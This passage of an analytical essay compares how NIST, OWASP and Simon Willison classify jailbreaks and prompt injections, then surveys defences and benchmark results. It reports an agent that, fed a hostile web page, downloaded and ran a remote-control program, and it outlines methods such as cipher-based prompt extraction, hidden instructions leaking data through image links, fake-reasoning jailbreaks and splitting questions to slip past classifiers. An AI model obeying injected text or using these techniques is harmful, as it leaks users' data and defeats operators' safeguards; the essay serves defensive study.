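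A safety filter can also have a prompt. In a test version of macOS, a Reddit user found what looked like a filter's instructions, which told a language model to label each request to an image generator safe or unsafe. Someone who manipulates such a filter into giving the wrong label has overridden trusted instructions, even if the image generator has none. Most people would also call this a jailbreak, but Willison's definition, which *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces, covers only filters "built into the LLMs themselves".

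### Case 2: a shop's chatbot writes a poem

The furniture shop's customer gets a love poem from a chatbot that is allowed to discuss only furniture. Pliny the Prompter demonstrated something close to this in July 2024 with GPT-4o mini, a small model that OpenAI had announced a day earlier and had trained to give priority to its system prompt. In this test, the system prompt told the model to translate English into French. Pliny pretended that the text for translation had ended, set a new rule that all answers should be in English, and asked for a haiku.

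All four definitions make this a prompt injection. Whether it is also a jailbreak depends on which rule the user broke. A haiku breaks no safety rule, so it isn't a jailbreak under Willison's or OWASP's definition. The 2024 edition of the NIST taxonomy supports either answer because its wording is inconsistent.

NIST's 2025 rule has a different problem because it requires a restriction on the model's outputs, and the prompt in Pliny's test assigned a task without expressly forbidding anything. Getting the poem is a jailbreak if the shop writes "Discuss only furniture" but probably not if it writes "Help customers choose furniture", although the shop wants the same thing and the customer types the same words in both cases. Treating every task as an implied restriction to that task would remove this difference, but it would also make every direct prompt injection that changes a model's output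 a jailbreak, and the two terms would again mean nearly the same thing.

A customer who doesn't know the shop's rule might also ask for a poem and get one. This is still a prompt injection under OWASP's definition, which doesn't require an attacker.

### Case 3: a user extracts the system prompt

At the DEF CON security conference in August 2024, Michael Bargury presented attacks on Microsoft Copilot, a workplace assistant. His materials included Copilot's system prompt, which told the model to refuse to discuss its prompts, instructions or rules. The prompt was extracted by asking Copilot for the text in a simple cipher that shifts each letter along the alphabet.

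The 2024 edition lists this goal under direct prompt injection, and Willison has treated leaked prompts as prompt injection since his first post on the subject. Under NIST's 2025 rule, the Copilot attack seems to be a jailbreak too, because the user got round an explicit restriction on output. If the prompt had contained no such rule, the user could have asked for the prompt directly, without getting round any restriction. Vassilev and colleagues note that even when the designer meant the model only to summarise a database or PDF, users can sometimes get the rows or text by "simply asking for them".

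People can also obtain a system prompt without attacking the model's instructions. Researchers at Meta trained a separate model to reconstruct hidden prompts from the answers to ordinary questions, and Willison described this as extraction without prompt injection. The prompts behind several Apple features were in a folder on the Reddit user's computer, so he could read them without sending the model anything.

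All three methods expose the designer's same secret, so the classification has to depend on the method. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* (2026) lists an OWASP heading for hidden context exposure that could cover all three, while "prompt injection" covers only the cipher. Willison doubts that the secret is worth much effort to protect, and thinks developers should treat a system prompt like the code of a web page, which anyone determined enough can read.

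### Case 4: a user pastes in hidden instructions

Greshake and colleagues describe a user who pastes a website's text into a chatbot without noticing the instructions in it. The user is even less likely to notice them if the screen doesn't display them, as in Goodside's invisible-text attack. Schulhoff recalls that Pliny doubted whether that attack was prompt injection. The doubt was reasonable, since the person who sends such text may not be the attacker.

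*Imprompter*, a research paper that Willison discussed in October 2024, demonstrated a version that used gibberish instead of invisible text. The attack began as a readable instruction to pick keywords out of the conversation and put them in the web address of an image. When the chat page tries to load the image, it sends the keywords to the attacker's server. A program then searched for a mixed-language string that had the same effect on the model but was unintelligible to people. The idea was that users might find the string on a prompt-sharing site and paste it in without knowing what it did. The attack worked on several products, including LeChat, whose maker, Mistral, later restricted images to prevent it.

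Willison called *Imprompter* a form of prompt injection, and OWASP's definition expressly includes input from a legitimate user. NIST's 2024 and 2025 definitions also make it a prompt injection, but neither set clearly classifies it as direct or indirect. In the 2025 glossary, a direct attack is one the primary user conducts, and here the user is the victim. An indirect injection comes through an outside resource "rather than through user-provided input", and here the user provided the input, so the attack is neither direct nor indirect. Under the 2024 definitions, it is both. It is direct because the user injected text that somebody intended to alter the model's behaviour, and indirect because the attacker didn't supply the prompt himself.

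Uploaded files are only slightly easier to classify. Security researcher Johann Rehberger used a zip file of employee reviews to demonstrate an attack on Google AI Studio, a tool for trying out Google's models. One review contained instructions to leak a summary of each file through an image address. A manager who uploaded such a file would supply the hostile text herself, but most people would call this indirect prompt injection because someone else wrote part of the document the model read. If she pasted the same review into the chat instead, it would still have the same author and harm the same people.

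### Case 5: a web page carries a jailbreak

Someone asks an assistant to summarise a web page. The page contains a role-play prompt of the kind that gets past safety training, and the assistant answers with hate speech that the user did not want.

The page is a prompt injection under all four rules. They differ on whether the attack is also a jailbreak, because it breaks the kind of rule that jailbreaks typically break but doesn't come from the typical attacker. Willison's definition of jailbreaking doesn't specify the attacker, so the attack counts as both. IBM and Real Python also allow an attack to be both. OWASP's 2025 edition seems to allow both names, but its 2026 edition makes jailbreaking a type of direct injection, so this attack doesn't count as a jailbreak there.

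NIST's 2025 glossary also excludes this case from jailbreaking, because the innocent user is the system's primary user. Yet the page's author meets the 2025 definition of misuse enablement, which requires only that an attacker deliberately bypass the owner's technical restrictions. He therefore has a jailbreaker's usual goal but doesn't count as a jailbreaker under the glossary. The 2025 edition's isolated passage on jailbreaking through indirect injection describes this case more naturally.

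What an operator calls an attack could affect the user. Vassilev and colleagues suggest that operators monitor for attacks and consider banning people whose intentions appear malicious. If an operator finds hate speech in a conversation, records it as a jailbreak and assumes that jailbreaks come from users, it might ban a user who was the victim of the attack.

### Case 6: an email makes an agent do something unauthorised

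Forwarding a file is harmless in itself and becomes an attack only because a stranger's email gave the order.

Bargury demonstrated a subtler version on Copilot. A user asked for a summary of an email that contained hidden instructions for Copilot to search the user's files and find out whether Microsoft's quarterly earnings had exceeded $53 billion. Copilot was to look up one web page if they had and a different page if they hadn't, then show the user a link that supposedly led to the email summary. If the user clicked the link, the owner of both pages would learn the answer. Copilot's users want it to search files, look up pages and show links.

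The user may not even need to click. Rehberger pointed out that Slack and Discord automatically fetch any address posted in a chat to show a preview. If an attacker can get a chatbot to post an address with private data in it, fetching the preview sends the data to the attacker's server.

Under all four rules, the email attack is an indirect prompt injection and not a jailbreak, because the order came from someone other than the user. A definition that assumes a hostile user gets this case wrong. Anthropic used such a definition in October 2024, when it described prompt injection as "an attack where a malicious user feeds instructions to a model". In the same passage, it recommended restricting internet access for its new computer-use feature, so it evidently had hostile web pages in mind as well. Two days later, Willison reported that Rehberger had put up a web page asking the computer's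 operator to download and launch a "support tool". Claude downloaded the file, made it executable without being told how, and launched it, which gave a remote server control of the machine.

Checking only whether each step is permitted can also miss an attack. The security company PromptArmor showed that a message in a public Slack channel could make Slack's AI display a link that leaked a key from a private channel. Slack correctly replied that members are supposed to be able to search public channels, but PromptArmor's complaint was that the AI had followed instructions it found there.

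### Case 7: one agent sends hidden instructions to another

Suppose a company's planning agent reads a hostile web page, picks up hidden instructions, and includes them in a job it gives to a second agent. The second agent then deletes some files.

Under NIST's 2025 rule, whether the attack is direct or indirect depends on who the second agent's primary user is. If the primary user is the planning agent, which sends the second agent prompts and receives its answers, the attack looks direct, although the planning agent is only passing on a stranger's text. If the primary user is the employee who started the job, the message is more like a web page, and the attack is indirect. The glossary defines an agent as software that serves an "externally-specified goal", which suggests looking for a person behind the agent, but it doesn't specify which person.

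The problem is smaller when the agents belong to different owners. Both NIST editions treat an email that spreads from one person's assistant to another's as indirect prompt injection. This seems right because the receiving agent works for someone else and the email comes from outside.

Willison's rule applies even when there is no primary user. It only requires that someone has added a stranger's text to trusted instructions, as happened with the second agent. But applying the rule requires knowing which text is trusted. The second agent's designer probably decided to trust whatever the planning agent sent, and the attack succeeds because that decision was wrong.

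OWASP's *Input threats*, a page from a separate guide to AI security, lists forging or altering structured messages between agents as a different threat from prompt injection. A genuine message containing bad instructions would presumably still be prompt injection, while a message with a forged sender would fall under the other threat, even if the second agent deleted the same files in both cases.

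### Recording the attacker, route and goal

NIST's 2025 rule handles the bare model well, whereas the 2024 rule puts it in the same class as a hijacked application. The 2025 rule is weaker in cases 4, 5 and 7, where the difficulty is the primary user. Willison's rule gives the most consistent answers on prompt injection, but it gives the haiku and the Copilot leak the same name. OWASP's rule is the easiest to apply but distinguishes least, because it gives the same answer on prompt injection in nearly every case, including that of the customer who innocently asks for a poem.

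Most of these difficulties come from asking one word to convey several facts. An investigator could record the facts instead:

| Case | Attacker | Route | Goal | Who is mainly harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Bare model | The user | A prompt with no trusted text to join | Forbidden advice | Possibly outsiders |
| 2. Poem | The user | A prompt joined to the shop's | Output the shop didn't want | The shop, slightly |
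| 3. System prompt | The user | A prompt, a reconstruction or a file | The designer's instructions | The designer |
| 4. Pasted text | The text's author | The user's own message | The user's data | The user |
| 5. Web page | The page's author | Material the model reads | Forbidden content | The user |
| 6. Email | The email's sender | Material the model reads | An unauthorised action | The office worker |
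| 7. Two agents | The page's author | A message from another agent | Deleted files | The company |

This removes the difficulty in case 5, since nobody needs to decide whether the page's author is a jailbreaker. It also resolves case 4 if the record distinguishes the attacker from the sender. The taxonomy's category of query access doesn't make that distinction, because it is based on the assumption that the sender is the attacker.

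It helps less with the other two. In case 2, someone still has to decide whether the shop set a restriction or only a task, though the record can quote the shop's prompt. In case 7, the table names the page's author because the example identifies him. A real investigator might have only the second agent's log, which shows a message from a trusted colleague, and would have to trace the message back through the planning agent to find the page. Better terms can't supply that evidence, but with separate fields, the investigator can at least write "unknown" for the attacker and still record the route.

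### The verdicts

A dagger (†) marks a verdict inferred from a definition. The other verdicts are based on a passage or example that classifies an attack of the same general kind.

| Case | NIST, 2024 | NIST, 2025 | Willison | OWASP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Bare model | Direct prompt injection and jailbreak† | Jailbreak; not prompt injection† | Jailbreak; not prompt injection | Prompt injection and jailbreak† |
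| 2. Poem | Direct prompt injection†; jailbreak by one passage† | Direct prompt injection†; jailbreak if the prompt sets a restriction† | Prompt injection; not jailbreak† | Prompt injection†; not jailbreak† |
| 3. System prompt, by cipher | Direct prompt injection; not jailbreak† | Direct prompting attack; prompt injection†; jailbreak if a rule forbids disclosure† | Prompt injection; not jailbreak† | Hidden context exposure; also prompt injection† |
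| 4. Pasted text | Prompt injection, both direct and indirect† | Prompt injection, neither direct nor indirect† | Prompt injection | Prompt injection |
| 5. Web page | Indirect prompt injection; jailbreak by the glossary† | Indirect prompt injection; jailbreak by one passage, but not by the glossary† | Prompt injection and jailbreak† | Prompt injection†; jailbreak in the 2025 edition†, not in 2026† |
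| 6. Email | Indirect prompt injection; not jailbreak† | Indirect prompt injection; not jailbreak† | Prompt injection; not jailbreak† | Indirect prompt injection†; not jailbreak† |
| 7. Two agents | Indirect prompt injection | Indirect prompt injection between owners; unclear within one company† | Prompt injection† | Prompt injection†; a forged message is a separate threat |

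## Whether the two attacks need different defences

If jailbreaking and prompt injection exploit different weaknesses, some defences should stop one attack and have little effect on the other. If they share a weakness, fixing it should reduce both. Researchers have published enough tests since 2024 to check these predictions roughly, although few researchers tried the same defence on both attacks.

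### NIST's shared list of defences

The 2024 edition of the NIST taxonomy concluded that no foolproof defence against hostile prompts existed. In the 2025 edition, Vassilev and colleagues describe many partial ones. Developers can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, test it before release and pay outsiders to look for faults. Once the model is in use, the operator can put tags around the user's text, rephrase the text before the model reads it, or use a second model to detect attacks. Each measure has drawbacks. For example, rephrasing can make the answers worse, and a detector may fail on the same inputs as the model it monitors.

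Vassilev and colleagues list these measures under attacks by users, but write that designers can adapt many of them to indirect prompt injection. Because none gives full protection, they also suggest designing systems on the assumption that an attacker will sometimes control the model's output. Their examples differ between the attacks. For indirect prompt injection, designers can use several models with different permissions, or let a model reach untrusted material only through a narrow interface. For attacks by users, developers can remove dangerous material from the training data or try to make the model "unlearn" it, so that a successful attacker gets less of it.

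Vassilev and colleagues cite a theoretical result that applies to both attacks. If a model has any chance of behaving in an unwanted way, some prompt will trigger that behaviour. Training that makes the behaviour rarer without removing it therefore leaves the model open to attack. The result doesn't establish how hard the prompt is to find. They still recommend testing, because it can make the prompt so hard to find that most attackers won't try.

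### Limiting what untrusted text can do

The best-known design that targets prompt injection alone is CaMeL, short for "Capabilities for Machine Learning", which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025. It leaves the language model as it is and limits what hostile text can cause. *CaMeLoT* (2026), a proposal for checking CaMeL's plans in advance, describes how the design works. Suppose the office worker asks her assistant to summarise the morning's post and send the summary to her manager:

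1. A "privileged" model receives her request and nothing else. It writes a short program, in a restricted form of the Python language, that fetches the messages, has them summarised and sends the summary to the manager.
2. Ordinary software, called an interpreter, runs the program and makes all the tool calls.
3. A "quarantined" model, which has no tools, reads the messages and returns a summary. The interpreter stores the summary as a value.
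4. The interpreter labels each value with its source and with the people who may read it. It checks these labels against a security policy before it uses a tool.

The stranger's hidden instruction to forward her private mail reaches only the quarantined model. Even if that model follows it, the model cannot send anything, and the program has already set the next step.

Willison proposed the two-model arrangement in 2023. It protects the plan, but an attacker can still change the values the plan uses. For example, if the office worker asks the assistant to send a report to the address in a colleague's email, an attacker who changes that address could receive the report. CaMeL's labels deal with this case because the interpreter can determine from them that the address came from an untrusted source and that its owner has no permission to read the report.

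According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL stopped nearly all the prompt injections in AgentDojo, a set of tests for agents, while the agents completed their ordinary tasks about as well as before. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) applies the design to systems of several agents. Hostile text that reaches any agent through a tool still counts as untrusted data, so it cannot change that agent's plan. This would help with the planning agent that passes on hidden instructions from a web page.

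CaMeL's protection depends on the quality of the policy and the interpreter. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that some features of Python make it hard to analyse a plan in advance and to give strong guarantees about where information will go. CaMeL also doesn't stop the stranger from making the summary false, which NIST would class as an integrity violation.

CaMeL protects users from attacks by third parties, but it does very little against jailbreaking, because it treats the user's request as trusted. A user who asks for forbidden advice in the form of a story supplies no untrusted data and needs no suspicious tool call, so any refusal has to come from the models' own safety training. For the same reason, CaMeL does not protect an application's designer from its users. It would not stop the furniture shop's customer from getting a love poem, although that attack is a direct prompt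 injection.

### Screening for harmful content

Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, by contrast, look for dangerous content and take little account of who asked for it. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, began with a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted kinds of content, such as explanations of school chemistry, and forbidden kinds, such as help obtaining restricted chemicals. A model without safety training wrote sample questions and answers for each category. The researchers varied these by translating them, rewording them and adding known jailbreak methods, then trained two classifiers on the results. One classifier checks the user's input, and the other checks the model's reply as it is generated.

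Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype model protected by classifiers and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a method that works on most questions in a subject. The testers spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Nobody got all ten answered in even half the detail an unprotected model would give, but the prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical. A later version refused more than 95 per cent of jailbreak attempts in an automated test, compared with 14 per cent for the same model without classifiers. It raised refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the cost of running the model by 23.7 per cent.

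*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways round the classifiers that further testing found. An attacker could scatter a forbidden question through harmless material and have the model reassemble it, or ask for the answer in code words that looked innocent to a classifier that hadn't seen the question. The replacement therefore reads each reply together with the question. To save money, it screens every exchange with a very cheap check on the model's internal activity and sends about 5.5 per cent to a larger classifier.

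This version protected Claude Sonnet 4.5, and testers made about 198,000 attempts to break it over an estimated 1,736 hours. They found one "high-risk vulnerability", an attack that got the model to answer more than five of eight weapons questions in at least half the usual detail. No attack got it to answer all eight. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the system flagged only 0.05 per cent of requests.

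These are good results, but the small counts make the improvement hard to measure. Testers had found 13 such vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts on the older type of system. At that rate they would have found about four in 198,000 attempts, so part of the difference could be luck. Cunningham and colleagues also report that experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for an intermediate version, using automated tools and a great deal of effort. Anthropic both designed the system and ran the tests.

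The classifiers have no obvious effect on the email attack, because a request to forward sales figures has nothing to do with weapons. This is an inference from the classifiers' rules, since both papers set out to measure protection against weapons information. A classifier trained to detect instructions hidden in emails would still have to determine who wrote the instructions.

Content classifiers can stop one kind of prompt injection, the kind that makes an assistant produce harmful content. For example, if a hostile web page makes an assistant write weapons instructions, a classifier can block the reply whether the request came from the user or the page.

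### Training models to rank their sources

Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) argued in *The Instruction Hierarchy* that jailbreaks, theft of system prompts and prompt injections all succeed because models give text from users and strangers the same priority as text from the application's designer. They trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to put the system prompt first, the user's messages second and material from tools last. When instructions conflicted, they trained it to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked one, or to refuse if that was impossible.

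Jailbreaks were deliberately left out of the training data, but the model still became more than 30 per cent better at resisting them. This looks like strong evidence that both attacks exploit the same weakness.

However, an appendix to the paper undermines this reading. Wallace and colleagues put the test jailbreaks in the system message, which has the highest rank, so a model that simply followed the ranking would have given them more authority than a user's message. The improvement probably came from something else the model had learned, such as recognising text that looks like an attack. The model also became more likely to refuse harmless requests worded like jailbreaks, which fits that explanation.

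A later OpenAI team stated the ranking as an exact rule. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, use four ranks: system, developer, user and tool. Let *B* be the set of replies that are still acceptable, which at first includes every possible reply. Starting with the highest rank, take the set *C* of replies that the next source's instructions permit, and update *B*:

- if some reply is in both sets, *B* becomes *B* ∩ *C*
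- if no reply is in both sets, *B* stays the same and the model ignores the conflicting instruction

Suppose a model ranks the system prompt above the user. If the system prompt forbids it to reveal a PIN, it will refuse a user who asks for the PIN. But if there is no system prompt and a user asks for advice the model is meant to refuse, no higher-ranked instruction rules out an answer, so the model should comply under this ranking. Even a model that followed the ranking perfectly would therefore need safety training to resist a pure jailbreak.

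Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini on simple conflicts, such as a system prompt that requires a certain word and a user who tries to stop the model from using it. Another model wrote the attacks and improved them as GPT-5-Mini learned to resist. A short program graded each reply, and the team excluded jailbreaks because such a program can't reliably judge whether an answer is harmful.

The training helped against both attacks. Unsafe replies fell from 6.6 to 0.7 per cent, and the model got the maximum score on OpenAI's fixed set of prompt injections against agents. When human testers adapted their attacks to the model, its success in following the higher-ranked instruction rose from 63.8 to 88.2 per cent. Its general answers became slightly worse, with their win rate against those of an older OpenAI model, o1, falling from 71 to 66 per cent.

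The fall in unsafe replies is weaker evidence of a common cause than it seems, because the system prompt in that test included a safety policy. A user who got an unsafe reply had overridden a trusted instruction, so the attack could count as a prompt injection as well as a jailbreak. The result does suggest that developers can turn some pure jailbreaks into conflicts between instructions by writing safety rules into the system prompt, and then use the same training against both kinds of attack.

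That only works if the model follows the ranking, and *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) cites several evaluations in which commercial models did not. It attributes the failures to models giving too much weight internally to the user's request.

### What the "role confusion" experiments attacked

*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) argues that models often ignore the tags that show where each passage came from and rely on its style instead. Willison reported that, in this research, rewording the hostile text cut the average success rate from 61 to 10 per cent.

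Despite the paper's title, those two figures seem to come from jailbreaks. Ye and colleagues tested six OpenAI models on StrongREJECT, a jailbreak benchmark of 313 harmful requests. For each request, another model wrote fake reasoning that justified an answer and imitated the target model's private reasoning. The target then received both the request and the fake reasoning in a single user message. Standard jailbreaks worked at most 4 per cent of the time on these models. With the fake reasoning, the success rate was between 17 and 52 per cent for the three GPT-5 models and above 80 per cent for the other three.

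The plausibility of the fake reasoning hardly mattered. Absurd justifications, such as one based on the colour of the user's shirt, worked 60 per cent of the time, and plausible ones worked 63 per cent of the time.

Ye and colleagues also tested prompt injection by asking an agent to summarise a web page that contained a hidden command to upload a file of secrets. A fake user command alone worked no more than 2 per cent of the time, except on one small model, where it worked 26 per cent of the time. Adding fake reasoning raised the rate to between 56 and 70 per cent on every model.

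To find out why, they trained a simple classifier on a model's internal activity, using identical texts inside different tags so that the classifier could learn only the effect of the tags. They then tagged ordinary user messages from real conversations as tool output. Across four models, the classifier still gave an average probability of 76 to 88 per cent that the text came from a user.

They used this classifier to predict the outcome of 1,000 prompt injections against an agent. The command was always the same, but the text around it varied, and some versions included a claim that the command came from the user. The attack succeeded 2 per cent of the time in the group where the command looked least like user text to the model, and 70 per cent in the group where it looked most like user text. A similar measurement predicted which jailbreaks would succeed.

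This is the best evidence of a common cause, because the same trick worked in both settings and the same kind of internal measurement predicted the results. But Ye and colleagues studied only jailbreaks in which the user imitates a more trusted source, and they acknowledge in a footnote that jailbreaking is broader. A user who asks for the napalm recipe as a grandmother's story, or sends a request in Base64, doesn't need to imitate the system prompt or the model's reasoning. Ye and colleagues leave open whether other kinds of attack depend on role confusion, and they took their internal measurements on only four models, all of small or moderate size.

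They also think models resist prompt injection mostly by recognising familiar attacks, and seldom by working out who is speaking. A model trained in this way to distrust requests to upload files will also distrust its owner's legitimate requests to upload them.

### What the benchmarks measure

Researchers usually test the two attacks with different benchmarks. HarmBench, JailbreakBench and StrongREJECT contain harmful requests, and the tester counts how often a model complies. In AgentDojo, an agent has an ordinary task and tools that return hostile text, and the tester checks whether the agent carries out the attacker's task. Vassilev and colleagues sort the benchmarks the same way. They place AgentHarm, which tests agents, with the jailbreak benchmarks, so an attack on a model with tools is not necessarily a prompt injection.

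Because a model can resist one attack and fail against the other, a good score on one kind of benchmark is little evidence of a good score on the other. The separate benchmarks also make the defences look more specialised than anyone has shown them to be. A team that builds a defence against prompt injection tests it on AgentDojo and has little reason to try HarmBench. The claims that CaMeL does nothing about jailbreaks and that weapons classifiers do nothing about the email attack are based on how those defences are designed. Both claims are probably correct, but running each defence on both kinds of benchmark would be a better test.

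These are the main results published in 2026 for relatively recent models:

| Attack | Model | Test | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | Claude Sonnet 4.5 with classifiers | About 198,000 attempts to get weapons information | One high-risk vulnerability | Cunningham and colleagues |
| Jailbreak | Three GPT-5 models | Harmful requests with fake reasoning | 17 to 52 per cent succeeded | Ye and colleagues |
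| Prompt injection | OpenAI models | A fake user command on a web page | 0 to 2 per cent succeeded, with one exception at 26 per cent | Ye and colleagues |
| Prompt injection | OpenAI models | The same command with fake reasoning | 56 to 70 per cent succeeded | Ye and colleagues |
| Prompt injection | GPT-5-Mini after training on ranked sources | A fixed set of attacks on agents | Top of the scale | Guo and colleagues |

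The rows show that a model can resist nearly every familiar attack and still fail often against a new one. They don't show whether jailbreaking or prompt injection is easier, because the tests differ in difficulty and in what counts as success.

In May 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4 resisted 71 per cent of prompt injection attacks on its own and 89 per cent with extra safeguards. Willison thought letting one attack in ten through was still very bad, since even stopping 99 per cent of attacks is "a failing grade" in application security.

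All these models now have successors, so the rates are a poor guide to the products people use today. The companies' claims about the newer models are often less specific. Willison noted in June 2026 that Anthropic still said nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Claude Mythos, but that claim doesn't give the success rate of narrower attacks.

### Attackers who adapt

Most papers that propose a defence test it on a fixed list of old attacks or on automated attacks that aren't tailored to it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences, some for jailbreaks and others for prompt injection, against attackers who knew the design and had plenty of time and computing power.

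The researchers used several kinds of automated search and held a competition with more than 500 human participants. Reported attack success rates against most of the defences had been near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of them.

Two defences against prompt injection show how misleading the older tests could be. Spotlighting marks parts of the prompt so that the model can tell trusted text from untrusted text, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. The fixed attacks in AgentDojo succeeded as little as 1 per cent of the time against them, but an automated search that adapted to the defence succeeded more than 95 per cent of the time. Two kinds of adaptive search also beat RPO, which adds an optimised prompt to prevent jailbreaks, in 96 and 98 per cent of cases on HarmBench.

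The same adaptive search methods defeated defences against both jailbreaking and prompt injection, but such methods work against many machine learning systems. Nasr and colleagues point out that researchers have also repeatedly broken defences against evasion, backdoors and poisoning. The shared result therefore doesn't show that jailbreaking and prompt injection have a weakness in common, or that they are more similar to each other than to evasion attacks such as altering a stop sign to fool a self-driving car.

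The results favour defences that keep working after the model has failed. In CaMeL, an attacker who fully controls the quarantined model still cannot use tools, so a cleverer prompt gains him little unless the policy or the interpreter has a fault. Jailbreaking has no closely equivalent defence, because the model's answer is itself the harm. A second model can check the answer, but an attacker can try to deceive that model too. The most important practical difference between the attacks may be that designers can contain much prompt injection by restricting an agent's powers, but can contain a jailbreak only by blocking the answer or making sure the model never had the information.

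### Whether the defences match the definitions

Defences against jailbreaking and prompt injection overlap. The following table shows how each defence should affect four attacks if it works as intended. Most entries are inferred from the defences' designs, because researchers have not tested every combination.

| Attack | CaMeL | Weapons classifiers | Ranking instructions by source |
|---|---|---|---|
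| A user gets weapons advice from a bare model | No protection | Blocks the answer | No protection |
| A customer overrides the furniture shop's prompt to get a poem | No protection | No protection | Ignores the customer's instruction |
| A stranger's email tries to steal private mail | Blocks the theft | No protection | Ignores the stranger's instruction |
| A web page makes an assistant write out weapons advice | Limits which tools the page can affect, but may not stop the text | Blocks the answer | Ignores the page's instruction |

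CaMeL distinguishes third parties from users, so it treats direct and indirect prompt injection differently. The classifiers detect dangerous content regardless of who asked for it. Only the ranking of instructions matches the distinction between prompt injection and jailbreaking in NIST's 2025 glossary and Willison's definition. The ranking helps when a less trusted source tries to override a more trusted one, but not when a user attacks a model that has no instructions outranking the user's.

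This supports the claim that the 2025 definition of prompt injection identifies a real weakness. However, no existing model ranks its sources perfectly, and the training that developers use to improve this ranking may also teach models to recognise attacks in general. An improvement against both attacks could therefore mean that they exploit one shared weakness, that the same training reduces two separate weaknesses, or that the model has become more likely to treat any input as an attack.

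The evidence also cannot establish what people should call the attacks. OWASP could keep jailbreaking under prompt injection and still recommend different defences for each, as it partly did in its 2025 edition. NIST separates the terms in its glossary but puts many of the defences in one list. A designer who follows either scheme still has to ask who might attack the system and what the attack could achieve. For the office worker's assistant, the first defence would be to limit mail forwarding, and for a public chatbot with extensive chemistry knowledge, it would be to check the chatbot's answers.
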